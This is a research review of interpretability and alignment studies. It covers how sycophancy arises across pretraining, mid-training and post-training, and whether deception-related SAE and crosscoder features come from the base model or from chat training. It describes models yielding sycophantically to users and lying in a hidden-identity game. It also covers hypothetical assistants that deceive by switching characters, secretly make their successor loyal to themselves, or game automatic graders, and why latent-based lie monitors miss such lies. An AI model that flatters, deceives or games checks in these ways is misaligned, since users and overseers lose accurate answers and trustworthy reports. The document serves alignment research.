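$$\delta = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r}\big[P(r,\text{wrong}) - P(r,\text{acceptable})\big]$$

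Deference has a maximum of 0.5, at which the user's opinion completely determines the second verdict. The Olmo 3 7B base model scores 0.42 on deference and 0.54 on capitulation.

### How much the models yield

In Olmo 3 7B, yielding increased sharply when mid-training introduced instruction data. Between the end of the first pretraining stage and step 2,000 of mid-training, capitulation to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 and deference from 0.21 to 0.43. Capitulation to bare challenges rose about 2,000 steps later.

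Part of the increase comes from the model changing its verdict less often without pressure. At the end of the first stage, it dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time even after the neutral remark. The reported averages imply that this rate fell to about 32% by step 2,000, while the rate after an opposing opinion rose from about 70% to 91%. About two fifths of the rise in capitulation therefore comes from fewer flips without pressure, and three fifths from more flips under pressure.

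The model also deferred to users' opinions before it saw the instruction data. When the user stated an opinion along with the question, before the assistant had answered, deference was about 0.33, and it stayed there as mid-training began. Mid-training seems to have extended this tendency to cases where the assistant has already answered.

Other lineages developed differently. Apertus 8B's capitulation score stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, with no lasting trend. SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27, and the released model scored 0.30. K2-Horizon 3.7B already deferred and capitulated at its first measured checkpoint, and neither behaviour showed a lasting trend over 53 checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training.

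Post-training then increased capitulation in some models and reduced it in others. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change in capitulation from base to released model was 0.11. In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation fell during post-training for the ordinary chat model (Instruct) and rose during post-training for the reasoning model (Think). The common view that preference training creates sycophancy is therefore too simple, at least for this measure.

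However, a forced choice between two words may not predict how a model responds in a long conversation. Huang and Cai also marked the speakers with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels so that base models could follow the exchange, and the mid-training rise in Olmo 3 7B appears with these labels. It is unknown whether the rise would also appear with the model's own chat format, because the early checkpoints failed a basic comprehension test in that format.

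### Which questions the models yield on

Two models can yield to opposing opinions equally often on average but on different questions. After an opposing opinion about the peanut cookies, Hermes 3 8B's flip probability rose from 0.12 to 0.94. The flip probability of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model, rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

Huang and Cai call the list of a model's responses to pressure, one for each question, its item map. They asked how well the map of an earlier checkpoint predicts that of the released model. Some questions flip easily without pressure in both models, which would make the maps look alike. So they first predicted the released model's map from the earlier checkpoint's unpressured responses alone, then added the checkpoint's own map and measured the improvement on held-out questions:

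$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error with unpressured responses and map}}{\text{squared error with unpressured responses alone}}$$

A value of 0 means the map adds nothing, and 1 means it removes all the remaining error. The table gives the values for opposing opinions on the moral accounts. A sibling is a model released from the same base after different post-training.

| Released model | Base model | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
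|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

So the base models already yield, but post-training largely determines where the released models do. Closeness in training alone doesn't explain why a DPO checkpoint predicts the released model's map well. Neighbouring checkpoints within the pretraining of the Olmo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models are also close in training, yet they usually predict each other's maps poorly, with median values between 0.01 and 0.13.

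Models trained by RL directly from the base model are an exception. Huang and Cai tested five such versions of Olmo 3 7B on a broader map that combines 13 kinds of pressure. With plain speaker labels, the base model's map scored between 0.33 and 0.94, highest for the versions trained on mathematics and code and lowest for one trained to follow instructions. With the chat format, the range was 0.05 to 0.76. RL on mathematics may leave the model's responses to opinions mostly unchanged, whereas SFT and DPO train on conversations.

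A base model could also contain information about the later map that doesn't show in its behaviour. To test this, Huang and Cai added a linear prediction from the residual stream at three-quarter depth. Using the base model's activations removed another 7% of the original error for the two Olmo 3 7B models and 17% to 18% for the two 32B ones. Activations from eight unrelated lineages also reduced the error slightly, so part of this small gain isn't specific to the base model.

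A single direction for the user's opinion could drive yielding in both models, with post-training changing how much it affects the answer to each question, so these results don't show that post-training created new sycophancy features. The maps do show that a safety test of the base model would poorly predict the released model's weak points. On Tülu 3 70B, the fifth of questions that most affected the DPO checkpoint included 90% of the fifth that most affected the released model. The figure for the best sibling was 50%, and chance would give 20%.

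### Giving up an answer of its own

A model that abandons a planted verdict may never have agreed with it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) instead let the model answer first. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and reached a partly different conclusion.

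They separate how firmly a model holds its answer from how strongly a suggestion moves it. Suppose the model prefers answer $\hat{a}$ and the user suggests $x$. The model's initial lead is

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p(\hat{a}) - \log p(x)$$

The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a push of 2 changes the answer when the lead is 1 but not when it is 5. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, so a chat model may change its answer less often even when the push is the same.

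When the suggestion came with the question, every base model moved towards it. The base models also ranked sources much as their chat versions did. Yao and colleagues compared pairs of suggestions, such as one from a professor and one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 cases, the base and chat versions agreed on which suggestion had more effect. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half as much effect as the professor's statement, so some of what looks like deference is a simpler tendency to repeat a letter that appears in the prompt.

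The result was different when the user only challenged the answer, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that could be measured mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty, and the released models gave up more than half of those they were least certain of. In OLMo 2, this tendency grew at each stage of post-training, whereas in Tülu 3 it was strongest after SFT and DPO reduced it.

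Yao and colleagues conclude that deference comes from pretraining and capitulation from post-training, but Huang and Cai find both before post-training in most lineages. Their different procedures probably explain part of the disagreement, since a model should abandon a planted verdict more easily than an answer it chose itself. A reply that names an alternative is also more likely to make the model switch than a bare challenge. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the Llama 3.1 8B base model switched on about half the questions when the user named another answer.

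How much of the behaviour appears before post-training also depends on the model. On a set of factual claims, Huang and Cai found a capitulation score of 0.39 for Olmo 3 7B's base model but only 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B's. Three chat models trained from that Llama base scored between 0.12 and 0.25. Researchers who studied only the Llama models could easily conclude that post-training creates most of the behaviour, but they would find much of it in Olmo 3's base model. Yao and colleagues did not test Olmo 3.

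### Looking for later flips in base activations

Even if a base model rarely gives in to misleading cues, its activations might already distinguish the questions on which the chat model will give in. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five model families with seven kinds of cue, including a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant fact and worked examples with wrong answers.

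For each chat model, they collected questions that it answered correctly without the cue. They split these into questions where it switched to the suggested wrong answer and questions where it resisted. They then gave the same prompts to the base model and looked for a direction in the base model's activations that separated the two groups, so only the labels came from the chat model. Because the chat model may simply give in on harder questions, they repeated the test without the cue and subtracted the result.

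They scored the directions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped question scores higher than a randomly chosen resisted one. A score of 0.5 is chance. Leaving out Qwen, whose base model behaved unusually, the average scores were as follows:

| Cue | Chat model | Base model with cue | Base model without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Five other kinds of cue | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

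The base model's activations therefore contain a moderate signal for the cue closest to sycophancy and almost none for the others. The directions in the base and chat models were also nearly unrelated, with cosines, averaged over all the cues, between 0.04 and 0.10 in these four families. Gupta and colleagues infer that alignment training largely shapes susceptibility to the cues. In OLMo 2, the largest change came at SFT, when the share of correct answers that the cues overturned rose from 5.3% to 57.7%.

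The low cosines don't rule out an older sycophancy direction that keeps its meaning. The procedure finds the direction that best separates flipped from resisted questions at the last token, which may have little to do with how the model represents agreement or flattery. A direction for the user's opinion could be equally active on both groups, and this method would then miss it.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The heads that carry a stated opinion already do so in the base model. Post-training strengthens them but barely changes the heads that retrieve the model's own answer. For the ten early opinion heads that are strongest in the chat model, the average effect is more than twice what it is in the base model. Choosing heads this way exaggerates the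 difference, though, and a slope of 1.33 across the early heads suggests a smaller increase. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen an existing mechanism, at least for opinions stated in the prompt.

The studies also differ on how often base models follow such cues. Gupta and colleagues found that four of the five base models produced less than 4% as many flips as their chat versions, but in the single-turn test by Yao and colleagues, the base models often flipped more than the chat models. Gupta and colleagues gave the base models prompts written for chat models, which may have lowered the number of flips, but Yao and colleagues found that the chat format made little difference in their test. The cause of the discrepancy is still unclear.

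### Changing what the model reads about AI

All these studies compare models whose developers had already chosen the training text. A stronger test of pretraining's influence is to change that text and keep everything else as similar as possible. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter language models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, including mid-training.

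The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. For two more models, they added synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, that made up about 1% of the training tokens. One model's documents showed AI systems deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seeking power, while the other's showed AI systems behaving well in similar situations.

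To measure misalignment, the team told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered two actions. In one example, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the assistant's own goals. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action in situations that the synthetic documents covered (middle column) and in situations they did not cover (right-hand column).

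| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a very large effect, which carried over to situations they didn't cover. The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is much weaker. Adding them raised the rate of misaligned choices only from 45% to 51%, and made no difference in situations the stories didn't cover. A model with no preference between the two options would choose the misaligned one half the time, so both rates may reflect indifference more than a disposition to misbehave. Removing text about AI did lower the rate, but the filter flagged over 9% of the pretraining data and may have changed more than what the model learned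 about AI.

The team then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on the aligned documents. Pretraining text can therefore affect a model's behaviour even after chat training.

The model trained on the misaligned documents ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing many examples of bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, the documents gave the model a clearer concept of misaligned AI, and chat training used that concept to steer the assistant away from it. This is speculation, because the team didn't examine the models' features. They have released the models, though, so a crosscoder could show whether the misaligned documents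 produced stronger deception or power-seeking features than the ordinary text did.

The experiment has other limits. The models are small, and choosing between two described actions is much easier than carrying out a deception. Each condition had one training run, and none used RL. The safety data in post-training mostly concerned misuse by users, so more targeted post-training might have narrowed the gap. Training on the aligned documents also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned them on harmful data.

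### Conversations before chat training

Tice and colleagues found that adding the aligned documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with only about a tenth as many documents. After post-training, the model trained on them late chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. They also report that adding misaligned documents late could leave a model more misaligned after post-training, while adding them throughout did not.

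A small amount of text near the end of pretraining can thus have a lasting effect on the assistant. Mid-training data often include instructions and conversations, so a base model that yields to users may have learned to do so from examples of assistants. The behaviour would then date from pretraining, but the model could have learned it in much the same way as it would in chat training.

Intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B show that much of its capitulation arrived with mid-training. Comparing only the base and chat models would suggest that it came from pretraining. The checkpoints don't prove that the instruction data caused the rise, since other parts of the training data changed at the same time. Apertus 8B also had instruction-style text in its pretraining data, yet its capitulation stayed low until SFT. The amount, timing and kind of such text may all matter.

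Models can also pick up assistant behaviour from data that other chat models selected or wrote. Gupta and colleagues found that the base model of Qwen2.5 7B followed misleading cues more often than its chat version, with about 5,580 flips compared with 3,680. Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and generate some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result, but they couldn't test it.

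Olmo 3's early sycophancy directions show that something related to sycophancy exists before mid-training. Huang and Cai also cite a study of OLMo 2 in which the model began responding to suggested answers within a few billion tokens of pretraining.

To measure the effect of mid-training dialogues directly, a developer could run mid-training twice from the same checkpoint, once with conversations and instructions and once with ordinary text in their place. Running one fixed SAE on the checkpoint and both resulting models would show whether the dialogues changed when the SAE's sycophancy latents activate. The planted-verdict test would show whether the two models also behaved differently.

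## What a feature's origin says about concepts and dispositions

A reader might infer a feature's role from whether it formed in pretraining or chat training. On this reasoning, a feature from pretraining represents a concept the model learned from human text, so a deception latent from that stage would be no cause for alarm. A feature from chat training would reflect the behavior, or even the goals, that the developer trained into the assistant, so a deception latent that first appeared then would be a warning sign.

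A feature's origin doesn't reliably show whether it represents a concept or a disposition. GPT-4o's toxic persona latent came from the base model's dictionary, yet strengthening it was enough to make the chat model malicious. Gemma's chat-specific latent for a user's false statements detects those statements, but its activity doesn't show whether Gemma goes on to correct the user.

The second half is partly true. Chat training scores only the model's answers, so a latent that it created probably helped produce some answer that scored well. But a detector can help by supplying information that doesn't by itself determine what the assistant does.

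### Four combinations of origin and role

| Origin | Mainly represents something | Drives the assistant's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| pretraining | probably the "deception and betrayal" latent that was mostly inactive while a model lied | the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o |
| chat training | the false-statement latent in Gemma 2 2B | candidates for refusal and tool use, but no documented case for deception, power-seeking or sycophancy |

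The examples on the left are less certain than they look. It is hard to prove that a latent drives nothing, because it may have effects in situations nobody has tested.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) describes a candidate for the bottom right-hand cell. The researchers compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version that RL had trained to call tools, meaning to write requests in a fixed format that a program can execute. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder reserved 10% of its 8,192 latents for each model. They looked for reserved latents that were often active on tool-use text and rarely on general text. When they multiplied one such latent's contribution by 32 in the RL model, the share of answers that correctly named an available tool rose by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts.

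It is less clear that RL created the feature. The crosscoder's design gives a latent reserved for the RL model no direction in the base model, regardless of what the base model contains. Shared latents also worked, though less efficiently. Five of them raised the score by 47.5 points, and 38 raised it by 62.5. Replacing the RL model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction raised the score from 19% to about 50% on average, so the score is evidently easy to raise.

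When Shportko and colleagues passed the base model's activations through the crosscoders, the model named the right tool 6.8% of the time, up from 0%, but still never produced the required format. They infer that the choice of tool is encoded partly in shared directions, and the exact format in narrow features that RL added. That seems plausible, since web text contains little of this format. But writing a request in the right format is a skill, so even a feature that comes from post-training and drives behaviour may reveal nothing about the assistant's goals.

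### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah offer a general explanation of why features from pretraining would drive the assistant. Their persona selection model makes four claims:

1. Pretraining teaches the model a probability distribution over personas, including hypotheses about what the assistant is like.
2. Post-training updates this distribution, with the training examples as evidence.
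3. The result is still a distribution, so the assistant's character can vary with chance and with the conversation.
4. The assistant's character is a key determinant of how the AI system behaves.

The second claim amounts to Bayes' rule. If $h$ is a hypothesis about the assistant's character, training on answer $y$ to prompt $x$ has roughly the effect

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\, P(y \mid x, h)$$

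Suppose the model initially gives 90% probability to a competent and well-meaning assistant, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that they would insert a security hole unprompted 1%, 20% and 60% of the time, respectively. After one such example, the probabilities are about 27%, 55% and 18%. Carelessness is now the most likely explanation, but malice is about 18 times as likely as before.

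These invented numbers bear on a dispute in the comments on the post by Marks and colleagues. One commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are just bad programmers, so a model that stayed benign after training on such code would also have seemed to confirm the theory. The reply was that the theory predicts a rise in malicious behaviour relative to the original model, which the base rate doesn't affect. The reply is right about the direction of the change, but the theory doesn't supply the probabilities needed to predict its size. The commenter's request for surprising predictions made beforehand is therefore reasonable.

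Marks and colleagues also caution that understanding the assistant's character may not explain all of the system's behaviour. They note that post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling tools. They add that the assistant needn't be one consistent character, and that the model can fall out of character or simulate the assistant poorly.

Some of their evidence comes from how training generalizes. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying the United States has 38 states. Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, but not when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) later found a similar effect in models trained only on third-person stories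 about human characters. The assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled.

The rest concerns internal features. Marks and colleagues cite the good transfer of SAEs between base and chat models as a sign that post-training mostly selects among existing representations. The average quality of a reconstruction is weak support for this, since a dictionary can score well and still miss a rare feature. Three cases in which a latent responds to both fictional characters and the assistant are more specific:

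- In Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent for inner conflict is active on stories about ethical dilemmas and when the assistant faces one.
- In Claude Opus 4.5, a latent for holding back one's true thoughts is active on characters who conceal their feelings and when the assistant fails to reveal something it knows.
- In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a latent for panic is active on descriptions of panicking people and when someone threatens to shut the model down.

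The second case is the closest to deception. All three show that the finished model uses one direction for characters and for itself, but they don't include the base model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares base and chat models on emotions. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, detected emotional content equally well in both, although alignment training had changed the geometry of the representations. The paper presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. The result supports the claim that chat models inherit representations from pretraining, but a probe can detect information in a language model that never affects its own behavior.

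### Behaviour that doesn't look like a character's

Marks and colleagues discuss behaviour that seems to count against their theory. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its written reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then told the user this was incorrect, then apologized and said it was correct. An optimized string of near-gibberish can make a chat model comply with a harmful request, though it's hard to see why it would persuade any character.

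Marks and colleagues attribute all of this to faulty simulation. A novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who make the same mistake, and the string impairs the simulation a bit like alcohol would impair the novelist's writing. These explanations make sense for arithmetic and gibberish. But they would protect the theory from any counterexample if applied freely, because one could attribute any behaviour that fits no character to faulty simulation.

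Other observations show more directly that post-training does more than choose a character for the assistant's turn. In one experiment, a *user's* message says that a coin flip will decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it strongly disprefers, then breaks off just before the result. In the main example, the model continued the message with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the prompt, the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The assistant's preferences therefore also affect what the model writes in the user's turn.

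Marks and colleagues also count the chat-specific latents found by crosscoders as evidence against an extreme version of their view, in which the chat model is still just a predictor of its pretraining text. They say nobody yet has a good way to tell whether these latents extend the assistant's character or represent something learned from scratch. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short statement of the same position, expresses confidence that the theory captures an important part of how assistants behave now, but less confidence that it is complete or will remain a good theory.

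### A simulator, or an agent behind the character

How complete the theory is depends on whether anything besides the characters has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views.

On the *operating system* view, the language model is a neutral simulator. It runs the assistant much as the laws of physics run a person, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the simulated characters. At the other extreme, on the *shoggoth* view, the language model has goals of its own, possibly very strange ones, and plays the assistant only as long as this serves them. The name comes from a fictional alien monster that people in the field draw wearing a friendly mask.

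In the *router* view, which lies in between, post-training creates a fairly simple mechanism that selects which character the model plays, and this selection can serve a goal that no character has. For example, if training rewards engagement, the mechanism might switch characters whenever the user seems bored, even though no character is trying to keep the user talking. A commenter pointed out that there could be a continuum between a crude router and a shoggoth, and Marks and colleagues agreed.

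These views lead to different expectations about a deception feature:

| View | Where the feature comes from | When it is active |
|---|---|---|
| operating system | pretraining | when the assistant lies, and when a character in a story does |
| router | pretraining for the characters, post-training for the switch | possibly not at all during some deception |
| shoggoth | possibly post-training | when the model misleads people for its own ends, perhaps without any activity on stories |

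Marks and colleagues state the first expectation themselves. The last expectation is the least certain, because an agent behind the character might also have learned about lying from human text and could use the same direction for lying.

They illustrate the router with a model that has learned two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob's knowledge ends in 2020. The developer trains the model to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice normally and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so no character lies in the second case, but the system as a whole still misleads the user.

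A latent for lying characters might not activate in the second case. One commenter suggested training a probe on ordinary deception by the assistant and testing whether it also detects deception by switching. Another noted that researchers could deliberately build a model that deceives by switching, because models easily learn to change character on cue. The experiment seems well worth doing. If the probe missed the switching, researchers would know that a search for deception features from pretraining could miss it too.

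The evidence so far doesn't show which view is right. Without the chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continues "Please write me a poem about cats" as if it were in a code file, much as a base model would. Marks and colleagues count this against a strong shoggoth view, because there is no sign of a consistent agent outside the dialogue. The coin-flip result supports the shoggoth view, but a neutral simulator could also produce it if the assistant's traits leaked into the other characters.

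### Reused concepts and new goals

The evidence for reuse mostly concerns concepts. A fraud investigator and a fraudster both need a detailed concept of fraud and may well have learned it from the same cases. If a chat model represents deception with a direction from pretraining, that direction could help it either deceive users or avoid deceiving them.

Marks and colleagues can reply that these directions are more than vocabulary, because adding them to the activations changes how the assistant behaves. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) claims more broadly that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, and that the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain. The assistant could thus end up with a mixture of values that the developer never intended, even if every part came from ordinary text.

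The reply works for traits that appear together in human text, such as the villain's cruelty and wish for power. It is much weaker for a goal that combines old concepts in a new way. Suppose a coding assistant learned through RL to make its work look finished to an automatic grader. Pretraining text contains graders, cheating and unfinished work, so all the concepts could come from pretraining, but few characters in that text have had an automatic grader score thousands of their tasks. The origin of the concepts would show how the assistant represents the goal, but not where the goal came from.

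### Dispositions in the connections between features

A disposition might also lie in how features affect each other. Let $a$ be the activity of a latent for a user who wants approval, and $g$ the activity of a latent for praise in a later layer. In a simplified model,

$$g = \text{ReLU}(w a - 0.5)$$

where $w$ is the strength of the connection. Suppose $w$ is 0.4 in the base model and 1.5 in the chat model. When $a = 1$, the praise latent is silent in the base model and has an activity of 1 in the chat model. Neither direction has moved, and a base SAE would reconstruct both layers well in both models. The new disposition is entirely in $w$, which isn't an entry in a dictionary of activations.

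The change would still be visible in the later layer, as an old latent active in a new context, but the earlier layer would be unchanged. Most of the studies here analyse a single middle layer, so they would miss any connection that chat training altered in later layers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, acknowledge a related limit of their crosscoders, which may not capture all the internal structure that matters to how a model functions.

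This objection is hard to answer with evidence from dictionaries, but dispositions could still be detectable, because the altered connection has to change some later activity before it can change the output. Researchers can also study the connections directly with a transcoder, a dictionary trained to predict a layer's output from its input, which approximates a computation rather than describing a state. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) applies this tool to a model that has to keep a secret key. Comparing the same connections in a base model and its chat version would address the objection better than another count of chat-only latents.

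In the sycophancy experiments, base models already yielded, but post-training largely determined which questions the models yielded on. The item maps only weakly support the idea that connections matter, because new features could produce the same pattern.

### Reinforcement learning on a larger scale

Nearly all the evidence for reuse comes from short or mild post-training, and developers now use far more RL. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level through RL, without human games to imitate. Goal-directed behaviour can therefore arise without characters from pretraining. They expect much larger post-training to make a chat model less similar to its base model and give it more opportunity to develop such behaviour.

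They reply that training tends to reuse what already works. A model that can simulate many goal-directed people has an easy way to behave like a capable assistant, just as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes instead of growing a second set. They add that post-training grew substantially in 2025 and that, in their experience, the theory did not become a worse predictor over that year, though they acknowledge that this last point is an impression.

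The wider evidence on whether post-training only draws out existing abilities is also mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining text, and another in which small models seem to have learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

Shi and colleagues provide the most direct 2026 evidence about features. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data, once with SFT on worked solutions and once with RL that rewarded correct answers, and then trained crosscoders on the base and tuned models. In every case, the base and tuned models shared most latents. SFT produced many latents that were nearly exclusive to the tuned model, whereas RL produced only a few and mostly changed the strength of shared ones.

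This counts against the idea that RL is especially prone to building new features. An RL reward depends only on whether the answer was right, so training can succeed by strengthening whatever already led the model to right answers. SFT also pushes the model to copy the wording and style of each solution. The exact counts are unreliable because the crosscoders used the penalty that causes Complete Shrinkage. The difference would also be exaggerated if SFT strengthened more old features than RL did. Shi and colleagues also report that the most distinctive RL latents kept changing during training. But each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and they warn that latents from separately trained crosscoders aren't directly comparable.

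Shi and colleagues then looked at questions outside mathematics that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. For Qwen3-4B, 50 latents were consistently more active in the RL model on these questions. Setting them to zero made the RL model fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test. Setting them to a high value in the base model made it answer 21% to 38% correctly. They conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge and machinery but didn't activate it.

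That may be right, but the second result needs a stronger comparison than the base model's original score of zero. The questions were mostly multiple choice with four or five options, so an intervention that moved the model from its wrong answer to another option at random would produce the right answer about a quarter to a third of the time. Intervening on random latents at the same strength would be a better baseline.

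The study also can't show what happens with much more RL. Its models are small, and the RL covered only mathematics, where misleading anyone gains little. Long tasks with tools, imperfect graders and other agents would reward concealment more. A commenter on the post quoted *AI 2027*, a scenario in which training for long tasks first distorts the assistant's idea of honesty, for instance by making a convenient false statement seem acceptable, and later turns useful subgoals, such as acquiring resources, into ends in themselves.

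The commenter said that the goals belong to the same assistant throughout, although RL makes the model quite different from a mere text predictor. Another participant asked whether the assistant will therefore resemble the characters in the pretraining text less and less. If so, a deception feature could come entirely from pretraining and still serve goals that no human writer described. No published study seems to compare the features of a large model trained with this kind of RL to those of its base model.

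### Evidence that bears on a disposition

A latent's origin is a poor guide to its role, so it makes sense to test the role directly. The most useful things to observe are when the latent is active and what depends on it.

A latent is better evidence about the assistant if it is active on the assistant's own turns. Even then, the assistant may be summarizing a novel about a liar, or the latent may be responding to words that happen to be false. A good control is to show the model the same sentence as a quotation from someone else. If the latent is much more active when the assistant is the speaker, it represents more than the content of the sentence.

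A latent that becomes active only after a false statement may be responding to what the model has just written, as one of Gemma's refusal latents does after a refusal. If it becomes active before the first false word, it can't be responding to the false statement, though it could still be responding to a question that invites lying.

The clearest test is to remove the latent's natural activity and see whether the assistant becomes more honest, not just less coherent. Removing other latents with similar activity shouldn't have the same effect. A negative result isn't conclusive, since another latent may compensate for the lost activity.

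A change in what triggers the latent shows what chat training contributed. Run the base and chat models on the same stories and the same assistant replies, and let $\bar{f}$ be the latent's average activity. The change specific to the assistant's replies is

$$D = \left(\bar{f}^{\,\text{chat}}_{\text{reply}} - \bar{f}^{\,\text{base}}_{\text{reply}}\right) - \left(\bar{f}^{\,\text{chat}}_{\text{story}} - \bar{f}^{\,\text{base}}_{\text{story}}\right)$$

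If the values for replies rise from 0.2 to 0.9 and those for stories from 1.0 to 1.1, $D$ is 0.6. Subtracting the change on stories partly corrects for chat models having larger activations in general. A positive $D$ means the latent now responds more to the assistant's situation, but the causal test is still needed to show whether the latent makes the assistant lie or helps it notice that lying would be wrong.

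### Deception-labelled latents during lies

A few studies have tested what happens inside a model while it lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts a party game in which some players have secret identities. The model receives an invented record of the first rounds and learns that it secretly leads one faction. The other players then demand to know its side, and it will probably lose if it admits the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though some had as few as two trials.

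The team examined one of the smaller models with Gemma Scope. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team searched for latents with labels related to deception and tuned more than 100 of them down or up. The model still claimed to be on the other side, although the same kind of tuning did stop it from mentioning bananas.

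These findings are a problem for anyone who hopes to detect lies by monitoring latents with the right labels, but they don't show that the models had no internal representation of lying. Suppressing an inactive latent has little effect, and the team checked activity in Gemma but did most of the steering in Llama. They apparently tuned latents one at a time, so several could have served the same function. A model may also represent a lie in a game as secrecy or strategy rather than betrayal, since lying is an ordinary move there. The one active latent fits that explanation. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

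The results also differ from those of Wang and colleagues, who made GPT-4o lie about its tools by strengthening a deception latent. Wang and colleagues started from latents that had become more active after training on cheating, whereas DeLeeuw and colleagues started from labels. Choosing latents by their activity during the behaviour seems more promising, because labels are based on the text that activates a latent most strongly, and a successful lie usually contains no words about lying.

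Researchers can also choose features by their effect, but they then need a careful definition of success. In the transcoder study, the researchers changed active latents by five times their original strength, up or down, and kept those that made the model switch between revealing and hiding the key. This produced 112 "deception features". But they counted every answer without the key as deceptive, so a latent that made the model refuse openly or write nonsense could have qualified.

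DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and compared activations from cases where the models made the trade with those from cases where they refused. The two groups formed visibly different clusters. However, the most distinctive labeled latents concerned quantity fields, securities regulation and code for executing trades, so they may have separated the groups by subject matter or format rather than by any intention to deceive.

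*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested probes on several kinds of lie in Gemma 2 27B. Probes that used SAE latents from a layer two thirds of the way through the model did about as well as probes on the raw activations, or slightly worse. The SAE therefore kept most of the information that separates lies from honest answers, even if no single latent labelled "deception" carried it. The main exception was a test that pressured the model to cause harm, where the latents improved some probes.

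A successful probe doesn't identify a cause, though. In an earlier study, Long and colleagues instructed models to answer factual questions truthfully or deceptively, and simple probes could predict the answer from the activations in both cases. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) builds on that experiment by using an SAE to separate what a probe detects from what causes the answer. Knowing the cause matters more for predicting what an assistant will do than knowing whether the direction first appeared in pretraining or in chat training.
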